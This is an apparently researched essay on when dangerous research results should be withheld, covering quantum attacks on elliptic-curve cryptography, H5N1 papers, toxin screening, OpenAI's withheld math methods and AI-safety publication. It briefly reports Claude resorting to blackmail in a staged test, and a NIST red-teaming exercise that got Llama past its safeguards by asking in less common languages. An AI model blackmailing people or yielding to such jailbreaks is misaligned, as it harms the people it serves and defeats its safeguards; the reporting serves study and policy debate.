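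The same team had published its circuits for attacking RSA in full. This time it argued that elliptic-curve cryptography would take so long to replace that an embargo of a few months was too short. It still wanted people to know the resources an attack would need, because anyone who overestimates them may put off replacing their cryptography. But an estimate without evidence could frighten the owners of a currency whose value depends on confidence. Google also consulted the US government, according to *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026).

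Most of the computing resources the attack needs go to one calculation, which adds two points on the curve. Google wrote a public program that takes a secret circuit for this calculation, runs it on 9,024 test inputs and counts the resources it uses. The program derives the inputs from the circuit itself, so Google couldn't simply pick easy ones. Special software then produced a short proof that the program had run and accepted the circuit. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the circuit.

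A circuit that failed on one input in a thousand would pass all 9,024 tests only about once in 8,000 attempts. The full attack can tolerate rare failures.

Google proved an upper limit of 2.1 million Toffoli gates, the operations that largely determine the running time, for the faster of its two circuits. Looking up stored values adds about 0.2 million. *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (Ivezic, 2026) says the full attack repeats the calculation 28 times, which gives about 64 million gates and fits Google's stated limit of 70 million. The proof doesn't cover the nine minutes or the 500,000 quantum bits, because these depend on assumptions about future hardware.

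Two weeks later, the security firm Trail of Bits forged a better proof by exploiting bugs in Google's program. *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) explains that one bug let a circuit perform Toffoli gates without the program counting them, and another let it erase quantum bits in a way that a real quantum circuit can't. Google's unpatched software accepted a proof that the attack's main calculation needed no Toffoli gates. Google fixed the bugs, and its own estimates were unaffected, but the forgery showed that this kind of proof replaces trust in the experts with trust in the software. The firm could find the bugs only because Google had published the program.

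The secret lasted two months, until André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, published circuits that needed similar resources on 1 June. Gidney (2026), who had found Google's original improvement, explained in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* that the team had described the main technique in an earlier paper on a different quantum algorithm. Schrottenloher had read that paper and recognized that the technique applied here too.

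A public contest soon produced an even better result. More than 100 people and their AI agents competed to reduce the number of quantum bits multiplied by the number of Toffoli gates. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 26 July their best result was less than half of Google's.

| Circuit for adding two points | Quantum bits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
| Google, fewest quantum bits | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
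| Google, fewest gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
| Trail of Bits, forged | 1,164 | 0 |
| Schrottenloher, fewest quantum bits | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewest gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million |
| Contest winner on 26 July | 1,151 | 1.3 million |

The contest entry solved a slightly easier version of the problem. When Long and colleagues adapted it for the full attack, it needed 1,162 quantum bits and about 1.7 million gates, still below Google's figures. The comparison is rough because Google published only upper limits. *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (2026) describes a circuit that uses about 45% less counted work than Google's limit, but for the same reason, its advantage over Google's actual circuit may be smaller.

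Gidney concluded, "We should just publish openly." He gave three reasons why such secrets would fail even without a revealing earlier paper. Announcing a secret solution attracts people to the problem, knowing that a solution exists helps them find it, and criminals can learn from the proof whom to threaten for it. The third reason would matter most for an attack that worked on today's computers, because criminals could use it as soon as they stole it.

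Two months of secrecy made little difference to a migration that will take years, or to attackers who have no machine to run the circuits on. But the proof gave people reason to believe Google's figures before anyone else could reproduce them. The proof therefore makes more sense as a warning during an embargo than as a substitute for publishing. Trail of Bits likewise argues that such proofs can show how important a patch is but can't replace disclosure afterwards.

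### Access through a third party

Some defenders need the details themselves. Companies that make DNA, for example, have to know what their screening software misses in order to improve it. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) dealt with altered toxins that got past this software. These companies are a good place to stop an attacker because they turn a digital design into physical DNA, a step that *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* calls a key choke point.

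WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* reports that researchers generated more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins. The screening software still missed a small fraction of them after a patch. This is a good reason to keep the data restricted even after the patch, because the data could show a criminal which designs still get through.

In 2011, US government advisers proposed that two papers on H5N1 influenza be published with their conclusions but without the details. Publishing this way still requires a means of getting the details to people with a legitimate use for them. For the toxin data, a nonprofit vets requests, so researchers can check the work without asking its authors, who might not want to help a rival or a critic. But the nonprofit may turn away an honest researcher who has no well-known employer, or approve someone who later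 leaks the files.

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) released a preprint of *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, a study of malicious software that spreads by itself, before they had such a scheme in place. Before publishing, they asked university officials for guidance and told several Canadian government bodies about the threat. These conversations influenced their prepublication review and what they decided to release.

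The research team left technical details out of its preprint on the worm, weighing each omission against other researchers' need to understand the threat. The team members kept the worm to themselves but planned to publish their test environment so that others could try out defences. This was a sensible division, since defenders can run tests safely in that environment without having the worm.

The university was still working out how vetted researchers could apply to see the program. Until it does, they can't fully check the results, as with the first version of the toxin paper. The university will also be less independent than the nonprofit, because it will decide who may look for mistakes in its own researchers' work.

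## What is lost when results are withheld?

Outsiders can't fully check work when parts of it are missing. This was a problem with the worm study, and it arose on a much larger scale in October 2026, when OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical results but withheld much of the information about how it got them.

### Proofs without a method

On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 math manuscripts by an unreleased model to GitHub, a code-sharing site. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and sorted the published results into 372 families. OpenAI also published abridged summaries of the model's reasoning for ten families, and said an average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

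OpenAI left out the model's name, the full prompts and the computing time for each problem. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), a panel OpenAI set up in September, had urged companies to disclose the model, prompts and compute, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. One line of the prompt became public, which thezvi quotes as telling the model to find a full solution even if the problem was "open". Such an instruction is unlikely to help a criminal who doesn't have the model.

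Mathematicians can check a proof without knowing where it came from. About 300 of the main results, or 42%, came with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. For those results, the model's name would add almost nothing to the evidence that the theorems are true.

The missing details matter more for claims about the model than for the theorems. OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reported that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, replied that people should treat such claims as unverified until they can use the model to replicate the results. If staff had given the model hints, the theorems would be just as true, but the model would be less capable than it looked. Anyone planning for what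 AI can do without help needs to know whether that happened.

Sutherland also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems its model had failed to solve. Other mathematicians suspected that the model had chosen some of the questions itself, because they were so specific or went against what experts believed. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this.

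### Who does the checking?

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publishing them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. The company revised 14 more, repairing proofs and correcting statements. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit with finding the problems, while Infobae credits outside experts with finding the sign error.

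Few people had had time to look for mistakes when thezvi argued, soon after the release, that OpenAI's checking must have been fairly good because many mathematicians would love to catch one. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but more than 400 manuscripts had no Lean version, and a specialist checking one a week would take about eight years to get through them.

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. He thought seven were relevant and found only one with a formal verification, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found it overwhelming just to read the list of summaries, which ran to about 40 pages.

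OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data, not polished papers, and warned that some of the results without Lean versions could contain errors. When it corrects a manuscript, it keeps the earlier versions public. It also promised to fund workshops and to improve the citations and explanations in future releases. It said it was working to release the model responsibly but gave no date.

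Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first. That would have meant temporarily withholding more than half of the collection, and it would probably have served mathematicians better. Instead, OpenAI released hundreds of proofs faster than anyone could check them and withheld details that it could have supplied in a few pages.

A Lean version of a proof doesn't remove the need for human readers. The computer checks that the code proves the theorem as stated in Lean, but a person must check that this statement means the same as the one in the paper. In September OpenAI published a solution to a famous problem about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge later showed that OpenAI's Lean code did not match the written proof, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s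 approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thought the code probably contained a valid but different solution. OpenAI said its models might have found two proofs.

### A public claim with a secret proof

OpenAI withheld more when it announced a result about Yang-Mills theory on 26 October. Physicists use this theory to describe three of the four known forces, and OpenAI said its model had proved that the theory "exists", meaning it has a sound mathematical basis. OpenAI gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who would decide what to do with it.

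Readers had to guess what the press release meant, as they did with Anthropic's lattice result a month later. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, couldn't tell exactly which theories OpenAI claimed to have constructed. *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (Woit, 2026) reported that AGMAI had called for the details to come out immediately.

On 10 November, the committee said it was satisfied that the model had solved this part of the problem. It published about a million lines of Lean code but still withheld the written proof, which its members said they did "not claim to fully understand", according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, called the proof a "very important milestone".

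When Woit saw the code, he objected that it established only a weak kind of existence. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, he quotes the official problem statement, which excludes this kind unless a solver also establishes further properties of the theory. Woit is a fierce critic of hype in physics, and the committee disagreed with him, but he could have objected two weeks earlier if the code had been released with the announcement.

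The committee eventually released everything, after what it called "a good deal of controversy". Woit recounts in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that it defended the delay by saying it had a responsibility to check an important claim before distributing it. This would have been a good reason to delay the announcement too. OpenAI had already publicised the claim, so the committee was withholding only the evidence readers needed to judge it. The secrecy had also become hard to maintain, because other groups were using AI agents to write their own explanations of the code within hours of its release.

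Missing details also make disputes over credit harder to settle. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on Navier-Stokes for about a year, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied it. In *A Modest Proposal*, Woit asked companies to say which agents and training data they used, what prompts they gave, and when. One reader replied that nobody asks human mathematicians to make their inspiration reproducible. That is a good answer if the only question is whether the proof is correct, but it doesn't help establish whether a model had already been exposed to someone else's work.

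People who fear losing credit may stop sharing their ideas. Bryna Kra of Northwestern University worried that OpenAI had made mathematicians more secretive, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research*. Mathematicians routinely discuss unfinished work, and losing some of that discussion could matter more than a few missing prompts.

### Safety research that stays inside companies

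AI companies may also leave useful safety research unpublished. For example, if one laboratory finds a better way to detect deception in a model and doesn't publish it, its competitors may waste months rediscovering it, or train stronger models without it. Outside researchers can't test the method or build on it.

Companies have commercial reasons to keep safety research private. Safer models appeal to business customers, so a good method can give a company an advantage over competitors. A bad test result can attract hostile headlines, as happened when Anthropic published tests in which Claude resorted to blackmail in a staged scenario. Anthropic would have avoided those headlines if it had not run the tests or had not published the results.

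The evidence that AI companies often withhold results is weak. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote in July 2025 that much of the company's safety work was unpublished. A former policy researcher there described needing more and more approvals to publish, especially for a paper about a problem with no solution. Researchers at Anthropic have said they are generally free to publish but have to decide whether a paper is worth the time. These accounts come from a few people, most of them anonymous, and nobody outside the companies can count how much work is unpublished. Much of it may be minor work that nobody bothered to write up.

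Some safety research also makes models more capable, which complicates the case for publishing it. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly to make models do what people want. The technique also turned text generators into chatbots that companies could sell, which helped fund more powerful models. Methods for supervising models on tasks too hard for people to check could have a similar effect, because better supervision also improves training.

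This is a much stronger reason to be careful with new training methods than to hide evidence that existing methods fail. When researchers report that models conceal their reasoning under certain conditions, other developers learn what to test for. The researchers can leave out any step that would help someone cause the behaviour deliberately.

Companies could share sensitive findings with one another without publishing them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, exists partly for this purpose, and it might reassure lawyers who would object to a public paper. But private sharing leaves out independent researchers, who are the most likely to notice if every member company has made the same mistake.

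### The red-teaming study that nobody published

Governments withhold inconvenient results too. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days red-teaming AI systems (attacking them to find weaknesses) at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. The US standards institute NIST organised the exercise with Humane Intelligence, an AI safety company. Participants found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. They could get Llama, Meta's open-weight model, to discuss how to join terrorist groups by asking in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati.

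NIST never published the completed report. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that releasing such studies had also been "very difficult" under President Biden. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment, so the political explanation rests on WIRED's sources.

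Officials could have made a reasonable safety argument for withholding parts of the report. A list of 139 working bypasses would help people misuse the systems, and Meta cannot update copies of Llama that others have already downloaded. But company representatives attended the exercise, so telling the developers first would have been easy. NIST could then have published a summary without the prompts.

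Safety concerns would not have justified withholding another finding. Participants tested the systems against NIST's own risk framework and reportedly found some of its categories too vague to be useful. Attackers gain nothing from knowing that, but it would have helped companies trying to apply the framework. When a developer or agency claims restraint in publishing, it is therefore useful to check whether it also held back the harmless parts.

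### Researchers who name a danger and stop there

Researchers who withhold material have not necessarily planned for misuse. Happe and Cito (2026), in *Recognition Without Mitigation*, examined 54 papers on AI agents that break into computer systems by themselves. In 57% of the papers, the researchers acknowledged that others could misuse their work, but they reported a concrete countermeasure in only 15%. Happe and Cito counted three kinds of countermeasure: reporting a weakness to whoever could fix it, restricting access for security reasons, and giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers. The share rises to about a third if general advice on securing a system is also counted.

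Half of the papers came with source code or the prompts used for attacks, and half came with neither.

| | Code or prompts published (27 papers) | Neither published (27 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged possible misuse | 70% | 44% |
| Reported a concrete countermeasure | 15% | 15% |
| Reported any countermeasure, including general advice | 41% | 26% |

The groups are small, but the researchers who published more of their work also wrote more about misuse and defence. Only four of the 27 papers without code or prompts gave security as the reason for withholding or restricting the code, and withholding or restricting it was the only concrete countermeasure in the group. The other 23 teams may have had security concerns they didn't mention, or they may have held back their code because it was untidy.

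Researchers were much more careful to protect their own laboratories. In 91% of the papers, they described precautions such as isolating the agent or having a person approve its actions. These precautions protect the experiment, but a criminal who downloads the agent can remove them.

In nine papers, researchers deliberately got around a language model's refusals, and none of the papers mentioned telling the company that supplied the model. Coordinated disclosure should have been easy, because it was obvious which company was responsible for each weakness. In most papers, researchers had little else to report, since the agents usually automated known attacks and only one paper described a new software vulnerability. Publishing the agents is also less dangerous than it sounds, because ordinary security measures still help against known attacks.

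Six leading security conferences can now reject papers that break their ethics rules. Among them, only USENIX Security firmly requires researchers to describe how they reduce harm or list the risks that remain. Happe and Cito expect that researchers could satisfy most of the rules by discussing possible harms without preventing any.

### What the law requires developers to disclose

Developers no longer fully control what they keep secret. The European Union's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) already require some disclosure, and New York's RAISE Act will do so from January 2027.

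| Law | Status in December 2026 | What the public gets | What officials get |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Has applied to new models since August 2025; older models have until August 2027 | A summary of the content used for training | Technical documentation on request, including architecture and training compute |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | The developer's safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | Reports of serious safety incidents; summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use |
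| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | The developer's safety framework | Reports of safety incidents within 72 hours |

The heaviest duties fall on few companies. California, for example, requires developers to publish a safety framework only if they have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The EU AI Act exempts many open-weight models with free and open licences from its technical documentation duty, unless they are powerful enough to pose systemic risk as the Act defines it.

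EU law gives regulators much more information about AI models than it gives the public. A developer has to document its model's architecture for regulators, who must protect trade secrets, but it doesn't have to publish that documentation. The public summary of training content can also be fairly general, to protect confidential business information. If OpenAI released GPT-4 in Europe today, regulators could require it to hand over much of what it left out of its 2023 report, but other researchers still wouldn't see most of it.

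California requires developers to publish certain documents but lets them redact material to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without defeating the redaction's purpose, and keep the full version for five years. This improves on a single sentence citing both competition and safety, because readers get a reason for the redaction and investigators can later compare that reason with the removed text. New York's law also allows redactions to protect trade secrets and public safety.

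California's summaries of risks from internal use are the most relevant to unreleased models. Companies send them to the state's emergency services office, so officials can learn about dangers in a model that no customer has used. The EU's duties mostly begin when a company puts a model on the market.

None of these laws requires a developer to publish its research. OpenAI could comply with all of them without releasing a prompt or a proof, and Anthropic could comply while keeping an attack on a cipher secret indefinitely.

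## How has biology handled papers that could aid an attack?

Many biologists depend on government grants, and their best-known dispute over publication began with two studies that the US government had funded. But AI companies mostly pay for their own research, so no public funder can ask them to hold a paper back.

In September 2011, Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had altered the bird flu virus H5N1 so that it could spread between ferrets. Flu researchers use ferrets as stand-ins for people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who ran laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had done similar work and reached similar conclusions, according to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*. Fouchier sent his paper to the journal *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

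Fouchier called the result "very bad news" and the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. But the finding was also useful. Until then nobody had known whether H5N1 could evolve to spread among mammals, and health officials need to know that when they decide how much vaccine to stockpile.

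### Advice to cut the methods

The journals' editors consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government on biological research that others could misuse. Its members come from fields such as microbiology, public health and law enforcement. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* reports that in December 2011 the board unanimously recommended publishing the papers only without the information needed to replicate the experiments. The board thought the security risks of publishing everything outweighed the benefits to science and public health. It also worried, though less so at first, about accidents in other laboratories that tried to repeat the work.

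According to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, the request had no precedent, because nobody had withheld the results of an approved, publicly funded project over possible misuse after the researchers had submitted them to a journal. (Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties, such as the ability to spread more easily.) The board's chair explained that the board did not want to keep the details from people who legitimately needed them.

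In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to a 60-day pause in making H5N1 viruses more transmissible in mammals. They also stopped experiments with live viruses that could already spread between ferrets. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, they extended the pause by almost eight months and formally ended it a year after it began.

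The pause stopped new experiments but did not affect the two manuscripts, which were already written. Nobody could enforce it, and the researchers who wanted to do the experiments decided when to resume them. It still lasted about six times as long as they had promised. It probably helped that few laboratories could do this work safely, because each researcher had a fair idea of who else might break the agreement.

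### Twelve votes to six

In February 2012, the World Health Organization held a meeting in Geneva about the two studies. It ended with a letter in which 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication, according to *One Study, Two Paths*. The US government then asked the NSABB to look at revised versions of both papers. The board met on 29 and 30 March, questioned Fouchier and Kawaoka, and considered unpublished data on how the virus was evolving in the wild.

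This time the board unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific corrections. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) sets out where the two sides differed.

| Question | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone soon misuse Fouchier's paper? | No. The mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air between ferrets | Yes. The altered virus appeared to spread this way and to be as dangerous as the original strain |
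| Would publication help public health? | It could improve the monitoring of animal and human infections and the choice of vaccines | Probably not soon. Wild viruses might evolve differently, and watching for these mutations could distract from others |
| What about other countries? | They might resent the United States for withholding useful health information, and cooperate less | Cooperation was essential, but the benefits of sharing this paper would take time |

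The first disagreement is the most striking because it was about a fact. Eighteen experts had read the same manuscript and could question the man who wrote it, but they could not agree whether his virus was still highly dangerous once it could spread through the air. If the decision had required unanimity, the six would have blocked the paper.

The majority also told Fouchier not to add information that would let someone build a virus that was clearly both deadly and airborne. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

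### Nobody to send the details to those who needed them

The board said new information had changed its view of the risks and benefits, according to *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*, a report by CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious-disease news service. Kawaoka also told Scientific American, in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, that members now better understood how the work could help public health.

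Ken Berns, a member of the board, told *One Study, Two Paths* that the board had found redaction would not work, because there was no good international system for getting the details to people who needed them and "no agency was willing to take it on". An agency would have had to decide which of the world's flu laboratories qualified, check the identity of anyone requesting the details, and keep the files secure for years.

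The law made it harder to restrict the H5N1 papers. US export rules generally exempt openly published research, so cutting a method from a paper could have made it subject to those rules. Scientists might then have needed a licence to send the method to a foreign laboratory, although many of the health officials who most needed it worked in countries where H5N1 was circulating. An agency that held the full papers could also have received freedom-of-information requests for them. Classifying the research could have damaged cooperation under the 1975 treaty that bans biological weapons.

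If Berns is right, the second vote is weaker evidence that the papers were safe. Some members may have preferred to share the methods with a few hundred specialists, but voted for publication because the only alternative was to share them with almost no one. Even the majority expected that other findings would soon need restricted access, and urged the government to build a system for it quickly. In 2025, when Microsoft's researchers needed to restrict access to their toxin designs, a nonprofit ran the system.

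### The Dutch licence

The US board could only advise, but the Dutch government could enforce its export law. On 7 March 2012, the Dutch health minister, Edith Schippers, told parliament that Fouchier would need an export permit to send detailed information about the virus outside the European Union, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* (2012). Governments normally use such permits to control goods and technology that could help someone make weapons. The American debate had surprised the Dutch government, and officials saw the permit as their only instrument, according to slides from a Geneva talk published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, or UNODA (2021).

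Fouchier applied for the export licence under protest. If he had published without permission, he might have faced up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). The Dutch government granted the licence in April, after the US board changed its advice.

The Erasmus Medical Center then challenged the permit rule in court because it could apply to other papers. On 20 September 2013, a court in Haarlem ruled for the government. The judges reasoned that publishing without a permit would have broken European rules meant to stop the spread of biological weapons, DutchNews reported in *Publishing research about disease-carrying virus needs export permit* (2013). Dutch researchers with similar H5N1 results would therefore also need a permit, according to CIDRAP's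 *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*.

An appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling in mid-2015. (UNODA's slides date the decision to 22 June and Arms Control Law to 15 July.) The court held that the lower court should never have decided the case, because Fouchier had applied for a licence and received one, which left nothing to settle. It did not find that scientists could publish without a licence, so the requirement remained in place.

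Scientists are left to guess whether they need a licence, because the export rules cover applied research but exempt fundamental research, and a study of how a virus might evolve could plausibly be either. A researcher who wrongly assumes the exemption applies could go to prison, so most would presumably apply for a licence even if they thought the law didn't require one.

The licence gave the Dutch government less control than the penalties suggest. *Science* and the US board had both received Fouchier's first manuscript months before the minister wrote her letter, so the details had already left Europe. The government also had no say over Kawaoka's paper. Refusing the licence would have kept Fouchier's version of the work from the public, but Kawaoka's methods would still have come out in *Nature* that May.

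### A toxin paper without its gene sequence

The following year, a team in California reported what seemed to be the first new type of botulinum toxin in 40 years, which it had found while investigating a case of botulism in a baby. The team chose to leave the toxin's genetic sequence out of its two papers in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* so that nobody could make the toxin before an effective antitoxin existed, according to CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*.

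Withholding the toxin's sequence was easier to justify than removing the methods from the H5N1 papers. Doctors could learn from the published papers that an unusual toxin existed, and few of them needed its sequence to treat a patient. The team had also said it would keep the sequence secret only until an antitoxin worked. Until then the sequence could help an attacker, and afterward there would be much less reason to hide it.

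A commentary published with the papers said that the authors had consulted several government agencies and "received approval to publish". *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin* later corrected this. No government representative had received the manuscripts, and the government had no authority to approve or block them.

The danger was also much smaller than the team had feared. Researchers from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the University of Wisconsin found that the toxin was a kind of hybrid of two known types. *A Novel Botulinum Neurotoxin, Previously Reported as Serotype H* reports that existing type A antitoxin neutralised it. The antitoxin in the government's emergency stockpile also worked.

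The CDC waited two years to receive the bacteria from the health department that identified them, according to GBH's *Worries about unusual botulinum toxin prove unfounded* (2014). That delay mattered more than the omission of the sequence from the published papers, because the CDC could have tested the stockpile as soon as it had a sample. A team that withholds a finding until a defence exists should give the people who can test existing defences everything they need on the first day. Otherwise it may keep withholding a finding that never posed much of a threat.

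### From finished papers to grant applications

Fouchier had already made the altered virus and described it at a conference before the NSABB read his manuscript. The board concluded in 2012 that governments should address such risks early in a project, not when a paper is ready to publish. US policy has moved in that direction ever since.

| Date | Change in US policy |
|---|---|
| March 2012 | Federal agencies must regularly review the risks of research they fund on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins |
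| 2014 | A second policy covers oversight by the institutions that do the research |
| 2017 | New guidance covers pathogens that could cause a pandemic |
| 2024 | A single, broader policy is due to replace these from 6 May 2025 |
| 5 May 2025 | President Trump orders a replacement for the 2024 policy and suspends funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" |
| 20 July 2026 | The replacement policy bans federal funding for such research |

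The May 2025 order came one day before the 2024 policy was due to start. Universities had already prepared for the 2024 policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) promised a new policy within 120 days, with real enforcement and less room for researchers to interpret the rules to suit themselves. The administration missed that deadline by more than ten months. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts as a government contractor, told Reason (2025) there was no practical reason for the delay.

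The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) covers any microorganism or biological toxin that can cause harm, whereas earlier policies relied mainly on lists. It bans federal funding for work that could seriously damage society and has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes. These include helping an agent spread, making it resist treatment and bringing back an extinct one. The ban would very probably cover Fouchier's and Kawaoka's experiments today, so there would be no federally funded results to consider for publication.

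Projects that only might lead to such an outcome can still get funding, but they first need a favourable review. The lead scientist must assess the project before applying. A university committee then helps weigh the risks and write a safety plan, and a single national review body makes a recommendation to the funding agency, normally within 90 days.

By comparison, the policy places few demands on journals. Under it, editors "could consider" stricter review for risky manuscripts. Authors must describe their precautions in a cover letter if the journal asks for it. A safety plan can also require researchers to warn a publisher before they submit a paper. None of these provisions covers when an editor should reject or cut a paper, which was the question the NSABB faced in 2011.

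Deciding whether to run an experiment is safer than deciding afterwards whether to publish it, because nobody can steal or leak a result that does not exist. But mistakes are harder to notice. The NSABB could reverse itself because it had papers to reread. If a reviewer turns down a harmless project, nobody sees the result that would have shown the reviewer was wrong.

Some scientists who favour tighter control doubt that this policy will help. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网 reported in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) that Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, thought the policy's wording was so unclear that it could be too loose or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thought the policy was meant to frighten people away from infectious-disease research altogether.

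The projects already on hold give their worries some support. Officials had suspended 40 projects in 2025, and about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept flagged projects paused until the agency had written its own rules and the review body existed. One part of the policy gives agencies 120 days to write those rules, which would end on 17 November 2026, and another part gives them 180 days, which would end in January 2027. In mid-November, Harvard Medical School's *Regulatory and Policy Changes* still advised institutions to watch for the rules. Late in 2026, researchers with paused projects therefore had no working way to show that the policy's ban did not apply to them.

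### Who enforces the ban, and what it leaves out

The agencies that fund research enforce the policy, mainly by withdrawing funding. They can cancel a grant and bar a scientist or an institution from federal life-science funding for up to five years. Scientists who realise their work may fall under the policy must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the declarations in which scientists say their work is not covered. A false declaration could expose an institution to a lawsuit under the False Claims Act, which punishes people who obtain government money by deceit, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*.

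These threats are serious for a university, which may depend on federal grants for much of its research, but much less so for a company that has never applied for one.

| Who does the research | What the policy requires |
|---|---|
| Anyone using federal money for the project | No dangerous gain-of-function work; outside review of projects that might lead to it |
| An institution with federal life-science grants, using private money for this project | Must look for such work and report it to its main funding agency every year; the policy urges it to stop the work but does not oblige it to |
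| An institution with no federal money | The policy urges similar oversight; refusing may count against it if it seeks federal money later |

According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all such work in the United States would take a new law. In November the law firm Jones Day (2026) still described privately funded research as something for a government working group to explore. Separate regulations on dangerous pathogens and on exports still apply to private laboratories. But a private laboratory can pay for an experiment that the government refuses to fund, and decide for itself whether to publish the result.

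The ban also does not cover work done entirely on a computer, even if it designs new biological agents, unless the work involves a country, institution or person the government has listed as a concern. The rules apply once someone proposes to make what the computer designed. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that officials from several agencies will instead monitor how AI is changing biology.

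### Forty thousand molecules that stayed on a computer

Computational research can still produce results too dangerous to publish. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes an exercise in which a drug-discovery model was used to search for toxic molecules and generated about 40,000 in under six hours.

"Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery" reported how many potentially toxic molecules a search had generated, how long it took and, in general terms, how it was done, but left out the molecules themselves. This was sensible, because chemists and governments needed to know that such a search was quick, and hardly anyone needed the list. However, readers could not check the figure, and, as with Microsoft's toxin designs, nobody had shown how many of the molecules would really be poisonous.

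Leaving out the list did not remove the attention hazard, because anyone with a similar model now knew the search was worth trying. The 2026 US policy would not have helped the researchers weigh this hazard, since it covers biological agents and toxins from living things, and they had searched for chemicals without doing any laboratory work.

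## Did voluntary secrecy work for nuclear physicists and cryptographers?

In 2012, no agency was willing to pass the withheld H5N1 methods to the scientists who needed them. American physicists had set up their own system for sharing withheld research with such scientists in 1940, after a looser attempt failed the year before. Cryptographers got a voluntary scheme in the early 1980s, but they never agreed with their reviewer, the NSA, about what needed to be kept secret.

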